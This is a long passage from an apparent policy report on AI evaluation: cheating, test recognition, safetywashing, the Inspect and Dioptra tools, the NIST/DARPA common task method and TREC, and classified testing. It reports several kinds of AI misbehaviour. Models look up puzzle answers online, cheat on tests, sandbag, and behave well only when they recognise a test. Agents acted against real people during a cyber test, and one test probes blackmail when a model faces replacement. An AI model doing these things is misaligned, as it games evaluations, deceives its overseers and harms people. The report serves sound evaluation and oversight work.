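The search included Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. NIST reports three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, one case for the older o3, and none for nine other models. In a single pass through the puzzles, three such cases would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. The center ran the puzzles several times for some models, so the real effect was probably smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are old bugs in public software, an agent could cheat by looking up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

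The remedies are much the same for every kind of test. Evaluators can cut off the internet, remove stray solutions from the test environment and use a language model to scan transcripts, checking a sample of its findings by hand. CAISI later published more on transcript scanning in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Scanning is probably the clearest example of a method that NIST could develop on commercial coding tasks and use unchanged in cyberattack tests.

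Interpreting the cheating is harder. Someone buying a coding tool would want copied answers removed from the score. In a test of hacking ability, removing them may be a mistake, because a real attacker would also search the web for a walkthrough. Cutting off the internet keeps copied answers out of the score but can make the model look less dangerous than it is. A propensity test measures the cheating itself. UK AISI used the same kind of puzzle when it found that all five models it tested tried to cheat.

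### When models recognize a test

A model can also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In the May 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then. The agent that UK AISI put in a sealed environment in 2026 worked out which organization was running it.

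According to the network, test results may not apply in the real world if a model recognizes that it is being tested. The network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model writes that it may be in a test. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, and how to measure this is still an open research question. NIST's list of open questions includes when a model's internal activations might support more reliable measurements than its outputs.

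Capability tests are less affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it is able to break into that computer, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Recognition can make the score misleading only if the model deliberately does badly. Such sandbagging is a serious possibility, and UK AISI's game showed how hard it is to detect, but testers can try to counter it with better elicitation or a little extra training.

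A propensity test has no such floor. Good behavior by a model that knows it is in a test shows only that it behaves well in tests. Suppose a model would sabotage its user's work in a fraction q of real cases, recognizes a fraction a of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The tester will see sabotage at a rate of

(1 − a) × q.

If 1,000 test runs produce no sabotage, the usual statistics put the rate of sabotage in tests below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognizes 90% of the tests and avoids sabotage in those, its real rate could be as high as 3%, and if it recognizes 99%, the real rate could be 30%. Another 10,000 runs would estimate the rate in tests more precisely without correcting this error, because good benchmarking practice reduces random error and this error is systematic.

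A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use. For example, it may cheat at a hacking puzzle because it recognizes the puzzle as a game, but might behave better in a real office. In either case, testers need a setting that the model takes to be real, or at least several settings that vary in how obviously artificial they are. According to NIST, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software for its agent hijacking tests and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Similar work might make propensity tests more convincing too, but a benchmark of 600 written questions doesn't require it.

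### Safety scores that track general ability

Even a well-run test with a safety-related name may mostly measure how capable a model is. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, scored many models on ordinary benchmarks and reduced the results to one number for general ability, the first principal component. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The paper then calculated how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed that number. Many followed it closely, so a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

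The models in that study are long out of date, but the check is still useful and takes little work. How to interpret the result depends on the test. If scores on an honesty test rise in step with mathematics scores, the test may be measuring knowledge under a misleading name. A hacking test that shows the same correlation may be working perfectly, because more capable models are often better hackers. A government can then infer that general progress brings danger with it.

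The network now advises evaluators to measure the parts of a skill separately, so that one does not distort the score for another. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 assessment instead combined hacking with mathematics, science and software in a single ability score. That is reasonable for estimating how many months one country is behind another, but it would hide the hacking ability of a model that was mediocre at everything else, which is the sort of model a risk tester should want to find.

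DualChem has results for about 30 models, which is enough for Scale to run the same check. If the models' accuracy scores on DualChem nearly matched their scores on ordinary chemistry exams, a government could use the exams for routine monitoring and have its chemists focus on models that did better on DualChem than their exam results predicted.

### Who pays for the methods that do not transfer

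The methods that transfer from ordinary benchmarks are useful to industry, so they have plenty of sponsors. NIST's laboratories and CAISI produced AI 800-3 together, using harmless benchmarks, and its statistical methods are as useful to a bank as to a weapons laboratory. Companies can also use separate tuning data, careful logs and searches for cheating. Congress can fund all of these without being persuaded that a catastrophe is coming.

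Uplift trials, open-ended attacks on safeguards and realistic propensity tests are harder to fund commercially, because few customers would pay to learn that a product helps novices make a virus. Britain pays for some of this work through UK AISI. Developers also run their own trials, but often leave out important details when they publish. Of the 16 experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed, 13 worked at universities or independent research institutes, one at an AI company and one in government. Industry researchers were reluctant to take part, so the sample understates what companies do, but it suggests that American public agencies were not leading the field in mid-2025.

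Scale built DualChem under an agreement that does not allow NIST to pay the company, and Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that it could easily build more such benchmarks. But human trials cost more than benchmarks and would need a different source of money.

CAISI is the obvious American body to provide it, at least for uplift. Its mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" suits uplift trials, which can demonstrate a risk, much better than it suits propensity tests of American models. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. At the illustrative price of $280,000 per trial, adding a 280-person trial to 40 of them would cost $11.2 million, slightly more than the center's budget for the year.

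## Can the same public software serve product testing and risk testing?

Software is much cheaper to share than a trial with 280 people. A government needs to pay for only one program if that program can test a model on both spreadsheet problems and hacking puzzles. The British and American governments have each built testing software and released it for free. Inspect, from UK AISI, already runs both kinds of test, and CAISI has used it for both. Dioptra, from NIST, could probably be adapted to do the same, but there is little public evidence that anyone outside the project uses it.

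### One question through Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. The software does the routine work of an evaluation, such as sending prompts to a model, giving it tools and recording what happens. UK AISI's introductory guide, *Inspect*, describes three main parts. The data set lists questions, each with a correct answer or guidance on marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, which can be a single request or an agent that takes many steps. The scorer marks the result.

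The guide's example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model is asked where Hannah will look for it. The answer is the pantry, because she moved it herself.

The solver in this example tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticize and revise that answer. The reply may be a whole paragraph, so the scorer is also a language model, which compares the reply with the word "pantry." Inspect saves everything in a log that the tester can read question by question. To test another company's model, the tester mostly just changes the model's name in the command.

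A hacking test uses the same structure with different parts. The data set is a list of puzzles, the solver is an agent that can run commands, and the scorer checks whether the agent submitted the right flag. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting the tester's own machine. Ordinary coding tests need a sandbox too, because running model-written code without one is unwise.

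CAISI used Inspect for both purposes when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to NIST, the center ran its agent tests with Inspect's built-in "ReAct" agent, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and using tools. The same agent rewrote command-line tools for PortBench, a test that would interest a software buyer, and attacked hacking puzzles, which measure a dangerous capability. It had a budget of one million weighted tokens for each, where tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

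### What the library contains

Anyone can write an evaluation for Inspect and share it. UK AISI set up a shared library with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*, 2024). The library opened with dozens of evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that developers commonly report.

By June 2026 the catalog, UK AISI's *Evals*, had 222 entries. The shared library, Inspect Evals, was the source of 129. The other 93 came from Inspect Harbor, a collection of agent tasks hosted by Meridian Labs, which helps develop Inspect.

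The table's rows follow UK AISI's own headings, and its columns sort the entries by what they seem to measure, based on their short descriptions in the catalog. Each entry counts once. Dangerous-capability entries test abilities that would help someone attack or manipulate others, or help a model evade oversight. Propensity entries test how a model tends to behave, including whether it refuses harmful requests and resists hijacking. All other entries count as general ability.

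| UK AISI's heading | General ability | Dangerous capability | Propensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, science, reasoning and other general or professional subjects | 172 | 0 | 9 | 181 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 3 | 17 | 21 |
| Scheming | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **178** | **16** | **28** | **222** |

About 80% of the entries test general ability, 7% a dangerous capability and 13% a propensity. Coding alone has 72 entries. The percentages are rough because some benchmarks appear more than once (FeatureBench, a coding test, has four entries) and some of the sorting is debatable. For example, a definition limited to mass harm would exclude two persuasion games, including one where a "con-artist" model tries to talk another model into donating money.

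In Inspect Evals, 39 of the 129 entries come under cybersecurity, safeguards or scheming, compared with only two of the 93 in Inspect Harbor. Many of Inspect Harbor's other entries are plainly commercial, such as a data analysis test from the payments company Adyen.

Nine of the 16 dangerous-capability entries are about cyberattacks. Only one, WMDP, covers knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that the catalog calls a "proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge." Most of the propensity entries have little to do with catastrophe. They range from a test of whether a model facing replacement will resort to blackmail to a test of whether an AI booking agent considers animal welfare when it buys tickets.

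The catalog is a poor guide to what UK AISI itself tests, because it omits RepliBench and SandboxEscapeBench, the institute's own tests of whether a model can copy itself or escape a sandbox. The numbers also do not measure how often anyone runs each test.

### An attack on an image classifier

Dioptra came out of research on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make models misbehave. In 2019 NIST sorted these attacks into three types, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). An evasion attack alters the input, for example by sticking a printed patch on a road sign. A poisoning attack alters the training data, and an oracle attack extracts information about that data or the model's internal settings.

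Attackers kept getting past new defenses for AI models, and a defense that worked against one attack on one model might fail against another. NIST's cybersecurity center therefore built Dioptra, a testbed for comparing defenses. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design in which researchers can swap data sets, models, attacks and defenses. NIST introduced Dioptra in 2022 and released it again on July 26, 2024, when it said the software could help users and developers measure how certain attacks "degrade the performance of an AI system."

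NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes the kind of experiment Dioptra is for. Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily an attacker could fool software that reads road signs. The researcher writes Python functions that prepare pictures of signs, train a classifier, alter the pictures and measure accuracy. The researcher registers these functions in a plug-in, and Dioptra chains them into jobs. The first job trains the classifier and saves it. The second loads test pictures and searches for small changes that make the classifier misread them. The third measures accuracy on the original and the altered pictures.

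Suppose accuracy is 96% on the original pictures and 30% on the altered ones. The researcher adds a defense that smooths each picture before it reaches the classifier, then runs the jobs again. If accuracy is now 93% on the originals and 75% on the altered pictures, the defense has raised accuracy under attack by 45 percentage points and lowered it in normal use by three.

Dioptra takes snapshots of the components and keeps the history of each experiment, so another laboratory can repeat it. This is valuable because even five attacks, four defenses, three models and two data sets combine into 120 experiments.

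An experiment like this shows how an attacker can compromise a product, while a dangerous-capability test measures the harm an attacker could do by using one. Dioptra's design doesn't limit it to the first kind. NIST describes it as mainly a platform for running custom Python code in an organized way, so a chemist could in principle write a plug-in to test a model with questions about weapons.

### Who uses them

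The best evidence that Inspect is useful to governments comes from the United States. NIST calls it the framework "that CAISI uses to run evaluations." CAISI also built its search for cheating on Inspect. Three language models scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for confidence that the tested model had cheated, and CAISI reported those averaging at least 5. CAISI says it later helped shape Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs.

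Developers also use Inspect. In 2024 Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to the software, including frontier AI companies, other governments' safety institutes and safety research groups, but did not name them.

Inspect and its library also change quickly. UK AISI published *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on May 20. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that now maintains Inspect Evals, released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* on September 25 and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* on November 23. The library advanced eight version numbers in 59 days, about one a week.

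Dioptra has less of a public record. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists two releases on January 17 and one on February 19. The February release lists 12 authors, all with addresses at NIST or MITRE, a research nonprofit. At some point in 2026, Dioptra's code repository had 1,019 recorded changes and Inspect's had 6,128, although Inspect is the younger project. Programmers differ in how often they record changes, so this ratio doesn't mean much by itself.

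NIST's project page for the software, *Dioptra*, describes how developers could use it to test their own models, buyers to test a model before acquiring it, and auditors to check compliance. In 2024 NIST also hoped that government agencies and smaller businesses would use it to check developers' claims, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*. But the project page names no outside organization that has done any of this. People can download free software without telling its makers, and security teams may prefer not to disclose their tools, so Dioptra could have many more users than are publicly known. Still, another part of NIST chose the British tool for its published tests of language models.

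### Why Inspect spread further

The simplest explanation is that UK AISI built Inspect for the models that people wanted to test in 2024. Inspect came with connections to the online services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Dioptra's ready-made set-ups run PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine-learning toolkits, so they suit researchers who have the model on a local computer. When NIST re-released Dioptra in 2024, Huang, a reporter for the trade site BTW, found its scope "a bit limited" for this reason, as GPT-4 and similar models were already available.

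Inspect is also easier to start using than Dioptra. A user can install it with one command and run a ready-made benchmark with another. *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example*, written by someone new to evaluations, reports that Inspect seemed easy to use and removed a lot of repetitive code. Setting up Dioptra requires downloading several software containers, configuring a deployment, creating a user and a group, and connecting a "worker" to run the jobs. That effort may be worthwhile for a laboratory that needs an audit trail and shares its experiments among many people, but it is a lot of work for a student who just wants a quick benchmark score.

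The first users probably mattered too. UK AISI was testing frontier models when it wrote Inspect, so its own staff would have quickly noticed missing features. Dioptra's first users were researchers comparing defenses, many of them for image classifiers, so they had less reason to add features for chatbots and agents.

Maintenance then widened the gap, because each evaluation that an outsider contributed to Inspect made it more useful to the next person. But someone has to check those contributions, and Inspect Evals now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report a fault or list an evaluation they host themselves. Nobody seems to have studied how much each of these causes mattered, and an American equivalent of Inspect released in 2024 might have done just as well.

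### What the tester still has to supply

Free software does not come with everything a test needs. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, is a harmless example. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, the data set went offline after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. The benchmark's code remained available without the questions.

This problem is harder for risk tests, because their questions often have to stay secret and the answers can be even more sensitive. An Inspect data set puts the correct answer or marking guidance beside each question, and in a chemical weapons test, that material could be dangerous to publish. A trusted chemist would have to write it and check the scorer's results.

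The logs need protection as well. By default, Inspect saves them in an ordinary folder on the tester's computer, which is convenient for a mathematics test. But if a model gives a good answer to a weapons question, the log contains that answer. When the model runs on a company's servers, that company may see the question, and a scorer hosted by a second company would send the answer there. A national laboratory could avoid these risks by running the same code on isolated computers with its own copies of the models. The main expenses would be the computers, the guards and the staff with clearances.

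Sandboxes also have to be stronger for risk tests. A leaky sandbox in a coding test might take someone a day to repair, but a leak can do much more harm when testers have told a model to attack. During UK AISI's own cyber test in 2026, agents acted against real people.

Inspect therefore supports only part of the view that commercial measurement prepares the way for risk testing. The two kinds of testing can share software, but here the risk testers came first. A safety institute built the tool, and most of the commercial benchmarks in its catalog came later. A government that wants risk tests does not have to fund product tests first to get the software. Because both kinds of testing can use the same software, a reader can tell almost nothing about the purpose of a budget line for "evaluation software". Spending on secret tasks, expert markers and secure computers is a much better sign that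 an agency intends to measure dangerous capabilities.

### Training on the tests

One objection, which is partly true, is that free evaluation tools also help developers raise their models' scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. An evaluation's data set and scorer provide much of what this requires. At least four entries in Inspect's catalog come from projects openly meant for training as well as testing: LiteCoder-RL, SETA-Env, and the easy and hard versions of Reasoning Gym. A developer could train a model on hacking tasks in the same way.

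The software probably adds little for large developers, which have their own training systems. Those four sets of tasks are also available outside Inspect, so a developer could train on them without it. It would save small developers more time, but it would do the same for small teams of independent testers who want to check a company's published score. An agency can also share the software while withholding the tasks. CAISI has kept PortBench private, so a developer who downloads Inspect gets the same agent that CAISI used but not the PortBench problems to train on.

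## Do public evaluations speed up AI capabilities?

Training on published test tasks is one way that government-funded evaluations might speed up AI. From the mid-1980s, NIST and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran evaluations of speech recognition and text search in order to improve those technologies. Both improved, and the evaluations probably helped. But researchers at the time had little money or shared data. Frontier AI companies have far more of both, so a public test of dangerous capabilities probably speeds up their work much less.

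### Mad inventors

In 1966 the ALPAC committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee thought the translations were poor, and advised spending on "important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals." American funding for machine translation then dropped to zero for more than 20 years, according to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015).

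Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he compared most people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and complained that nobody learned anything definite from their failures. DARPA funded one more attempt from 1972 to 1975, judged it a failure and ended the funding.

DARPA was also bad at judging the AI research it funded. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe program managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess their own grants. Grantees avoided embarrassing each other in front of the manager, who had to guess at progress from how nervous the speaker looked and how others in the room reacted.

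DARPA's solution was a contest. Researchers would work on the same recordings, NIST would score the results as a neutral party, and everyone would explain their methods to DARPA and each other. Liberman credits the idea to Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the NSA. Koch and Peterson say another program manager, Allen Sears, proposed it in 1985 and that Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other sort of program could have won American funding at the time.

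### What a shared score does

This was the beginning of the common task method. The organizers published a detailed plan worked out with researchers, and NIST released the scoring software at the start. Teams received training data and practice tests, while NIST held back the recordings for the real test.

The shared target let researchers settle old arguments. Two contests did more than years of debate to change linguists' minds about the statistical approach. In 1987 a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily. The technique behind it, the hidden Markov model, dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering," according to BBN's John Makhoul.

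Because the winners had to reveal their methods, the losers could copy them. Liberman recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon using the free software to test themselves every hour. They would change their system, check the score, keep the change if it helped, and repeat.

DARPA could check whether a team's claims were true and show its superiors a chart of falling error rates, which sustained the funding. Some groups found the shared data and discussion so useful that they took part without funding. In a talk summary published by AAAS (2011), Liberman said the method had begun as insurance against fraud, but its most important effects may have been making the field easier to enter and speeding up communication.

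The method spread through research on language processing. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference in the field used a published data set or a formal measure of success. At a similar conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and evaluation methods. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho calls the method the "crucial but unappreciated" reason for the success of predictive modeling, the branch of statistics that includes most of modern AI.

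### Thirty years of wrong words

The main score in the speech contests was the word error rate. The scorer compares a system's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I). For a correct transcript of N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Word error rate is a crude measure of speech recognition, but a computer can calculate it in seconds, which made hourly testing possible. Liberman once asked a phone, "When was Hadley Wickham's book ggplot2 published?" The phone transcribed "Wickham's book" as "Wickham zbook." Two of the seven words were wrong, an error rate of 29%, yet the phone still found the book.

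As systems improved, DARPA and NIST tested them on harder speech. In early tests, people read aloud sentences that used a limited vocabulary. Later tests used news broadcasts and then telephone conversations, in which people mumble and interrupt each other. The table combines results from Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues' *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Liberman's figure for telephone speech, and Microsoft's scores from eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017).

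| Speech | Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| News broadcasts, best system | 1997 | 16.2% |
| News broadcasts, best system | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | about 2000 | 20–30% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard), Microsoft | 2016 | 5.9% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard), Microsoft | 2017 | 5.1% |

Error rates on different kinds of speech are not comparable. *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, an undated article in Speech Technology Magazine, put the error rate for telephone conversations in NIST's tests at 25–30%, about ten times the rate for simpler speech. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people even on clearly read speech.

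Microsoft described its 5.1% error rate as equal to human performance. The figure probably overstates the system's ability a little, since most of the speakers in this test also appear in the usual training data. Still, a fall from about 25% to 5% is real progress.

### How to grade a search engine

In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents for testing search systems. Researchers had been using collections of 12,000 documents at most, because larger ones cost too much to build and label. NIST also offered to run an open workshop, and the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992 with about 750,000 documents.

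Scoring a search requires knowing which documents are relevant to it. At 30 seconds per document, one person would need about 6,250 hours, or three working years, to check all 750,000 documents for a single query. TREC avoids this by pooling, which NIST's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes as using participants' results to choose which documents to label.

Suppose three systems each return four documents for the same query, and their 12 results include only eight different documents. A person reads this pool of eight and finds that documents 1, 2, 5 and 7 are relevant. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

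| System | Documents returned | Relevant ones | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 50% |
| B | 2, 5, 1, 6 | 2, 5, 1 | 75% |
| C | 7, 2, 8, 3 | 7, 2 | 50% |
| D, tested a year later | 2, 5, 9, 10 | 2, 5 | 50% |

Pooling can underrate a system that works very differently from its predecessors. System D found document 9, but nobody read that document because none of the first three systems had found it. If it is relevant, D's score should be 75%. This problem is smaller when the systems in the pool are more varied.

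Search systems improved quickly in TREC's first years. Three researchers reran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection, so that differences between the yearly tests would not affect the scores. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997. The researchers' own system, SMART, had gained 20–25% a year on average, enough to double its score in three to four years. NIST likewise says that TREC's participants have doubled the number of useful documents a search returns.

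TREC still runs, and its set of "tracks" on particular search problems changes from year to year. Past tracks have included spam, legal records and genomics. NIST's newer contests, GenAI and AITE, belong to the same tradition.

### Three to five dollars for every dollar

NIST hired the research institute RTI to estimate TREC's economic value. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the program's cost from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million, or about $1.5 million a year. They estimated that American search researchers received between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for each dollar spent. The lower figure covers only organizations that answered RTI's survey, and the higher one is extrapolated to the rest of the country.

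RTI had planned to ask researchers what their work would have cost without TREC. Many couldn't say, because they would have done different research altogether. RTI asked instead whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount of value, then raised or lowered the amount depending on the answer. The opening amount depended on the size of the research group. For a company with ten search researchers who had used TREC for five years, it would have been

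($200,000 + 10 × $146,326 × 0.5) × 5 ≈ $4.7 million.

The $200,000 is roughly what a company would pay to join a consortium that distributes language data, and the $146,326 is the estimated annual cost of one researcher. Someone who hears "at least $4.7 million?" may well give a higher figure than someone who hears "at least $50,000?" Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the people who replied were likely to be those who had benefited. RTI had recruited partly through TREC's own mailing list. Of the 404 people who replied, RTI used the answers of the 93 who worked for American organizations.

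The study's most quoted finding is even weaker. On average, the researchers estimated that web search was 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, excluding hardware improvements, and attributed 32% of that gain to TREC. RTI took "215% faster" to mean that a search took about half as long, although it should mean less than a third as long. From these guesses, RTI calculated that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade without TREC. It sensibly left this figure out of the benefit ratio.

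RTI counted faster research as the benefit, which people who worry about AI progress could count as a harm. But the ratio measures how highly researchers valued TREC, not how many months or years sooner a good search engine arrived.

### How much did the evaluations cause?

The effect of contests on progress in speech recognition is hard to separate from the effects of data and computers, because there is no second speech recognition field with the same data and computers but no contests to compare it with.

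One rival explanation is that most of the progress came from data and computing power. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes statistical learning, supported by computing power and massive training data, as the most significant driving force in the field. It also shows that the supposedly failed DARPA project of the 1970s had already produced one of the first systems to treat speech as a hidden Markov process, and a search technique that stayed in use for decades. On this account, the contests of the 1980s arrived just as computers became fast enough for ideas that already existed. In Interactive AI Magazine, Liberman and Wayne, who helped found the evaluation method, list larger data sets and growing computing power alongside it as causes of the progress.

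The effect of training data is hard to separate from the effect of evaluation because some of the data came from the same public programs. NIST and its partners distributed recordings for training as well as testing. A government can speed up a field by giving away training data even if it never publishes a score, and none of these studies can show whether the data or the scores mattered more.

Contests are not enough by themselves to speed up progress, as the history of telephone speech recognition shows. NIST was still running them in March 2000, with entries from five research sites, while error rates were stuck at 20–30%. The large drop came later, when university and company researchers applied deep neural networks. Microsoft used a public test to show its progress, but that progress came from its methods and computers.

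Web search suggests that contests are not always necessary, either. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with "revitalizing" research on search. But he told RTI that its influence on web search began to fade in the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those used by companies. Web search kept improving because companies had billions of queries to learn from and a lot of money to make. If Varian is right, TREC probably didn't cause a third of the improvement between 1999 and 2009.

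The evidence for TREC's influence is better for the years before that. In about 1994, Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques when colleagues pointed him to a formula that another Berkeley researcher had published at TREC. He built the search engine Inktomi on it. The manager of a large search firm told RTI that reading TREC papers had saved it from pursuing several lines of research that others had already found unpromising. These are anecdotes, but they show the mechanism working as its designers intended, in a field where a few companies and universities had previously had no good way to compare their results.

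The evaluations therefore probably mattered most when a field was small, poorly funded and disorganized, and less once private companies had a reason to invest.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks changed the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Scientists usually judge a theory on many grounds, such as simplicity and explanatory power, but research judged by benchmarks was rewarded only for accuracy. The safest way to publish was therefore to make a small improvement to the best existing system.

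Papers in the 1990s often included a "learning curve," which showed how much data a system needed to reach a given accuracy. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves, so researchers now have less reason to build systems that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson counted publications from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2013 while work on other methods stayed flat, a result they call a "monoculture." Koch has also studied how far researchers concentrate on a few data sets (*The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, AIhub, 2022).

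Benchmarks can't be the only reason AI research lost its variety of methods, because the two coexisted for about 20 years. In the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian networks were each popular for a time, and each was reasonably competitive on accuracy. The variety ended when neural networks began to gain far more than their rivals from graphics chips and huge data sets. Koch and Peterson accept that computing power and corporate money also contributed. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop in which benchmarks favored neural networks, which were so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them without benchmarks.

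If they are right, the common task method has made the most capable AI systems harder to understand than they might have been. But a shared score speeds up work on whatever it measures, so it could also help with safety. NIST hoped its face recognition results would have a similar effect. A public contest in resisting jailbreaks might similarly get researchers to check their safeguards every hour, although developers could also learn to block only the contest's attacks.

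### Would the mechanism work on dangerous capabilities?

A CAISSI hacking test lacks most of what made the common task method effective. The speech contests gave teams training data, a look at their rivals' methods and a chance of a grant, while a developer whose model goes through the CAISSI test gets a score and perhaps some confidential advice on fixing its safeguards.

A developer also has to want a higher score, and few would want to top a public ranking on DualChem. If public scores speed up any dangerous capability, it is most likely hacking, because customers will pay to find flaws in software, and Anthropic itself publicized Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting them. Even for hacking, ordinary coding benchmarks already push developers in the same direction, because a model that is good at repairing software is often good at attacking it.

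How much a developer can learn from a test also depends on who can see the tasks.

| Test set | Who can see the tasks | What a developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Everyone | Train on the tasks, or check every new version against them | Cybench |
| Withheld | The tester, who publishes a description and scores | Practice on similar tasks and learn its score now and then | DARPA's speech tests; PortBench |
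| Secret | The tester and people with clearance | Very little, unless the government shares results | The NSA's cyber benchmarks |

Published tests carry the most risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Statisticians traditionally advised locking test data away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that machine learning researchers put theirs online instead, and that the field still made rapid progress.

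A withheld test prevents direct training on the tasks, but a developer can still learn from it by requesting many scores. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any of the test's 600 questions correctly. The best version will score about 54% by luck alone. Choosing that version raises the company's score without making its model more capable. The tester can prevent most of this by limiting the number of attempts.

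Keeping the tasks hidden does not remove the motive to compete. DeepSeek can read in a government report that it is eight months behind and decide to catch up, though it was presumably already trying to.

A government benchmark adds very little to what the largest AI companies already have, and they would not slow down noticeably if CAISI stopped publishing. They run their own tests throughout training, with their own tasks and automatic scorers, and don't need NIST's help to persuade investors. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. They quote Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, who said that "NIST no longer matters." Companies and elite universities also produce most of the benchmarks that researchers use.

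A government benchmark could speed up progress more in a field that still resembles text search in 1990. The design of proteins and other biological molecules with specialized AI models may be one such field. Much of this work happens in university laboratories, which have less money than the big AI companies and depend more on shared data. If a government published thousands of virus-design problems with an automatic scorer, it might advance that field as TREC advanced search. Keeping such problems private and limiting how often anyone can request a score would be much safer.

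## Can classified testing produce a science of evaluation?

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. This tradeoff matters most for the most dangerous capabilities. The United States has tested AI models for nuclear knowledge in secret since 2024, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring hacking ability. The nuclear work shows that secret testing can produce a tool that people without clearances can use. There is much less evidence that secret testing is producing a science, in which other people can check a result and build on it.

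### Secret from birth

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But certain nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, trace this "born secret" doctrine to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and ask how it applies to language models.

Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 court case. Howard Morland had used public material and interviews with scientists and officials to write an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the science was in the public domain but argued that combining the concepts was dangerous, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Language models also combine public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think there is a high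 chance that the law would treat a model's answer about building a nuclear weapon as "restricted data," the Atomic Energy Act's term for nuclear secrets.

A company can't write a good nuclear test by itself, because the people who write and grade the questions need security clearances. The author of a hard question has to know which steps are difficult and still secret. The grader has to know the right answer, and marking an answer "correct" confirms the secret to anyone who reads the marked paper.

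The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. It concluded in its *Research Update* (2026) that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design tests for dangerous capabilities or to decide what score should worry them.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

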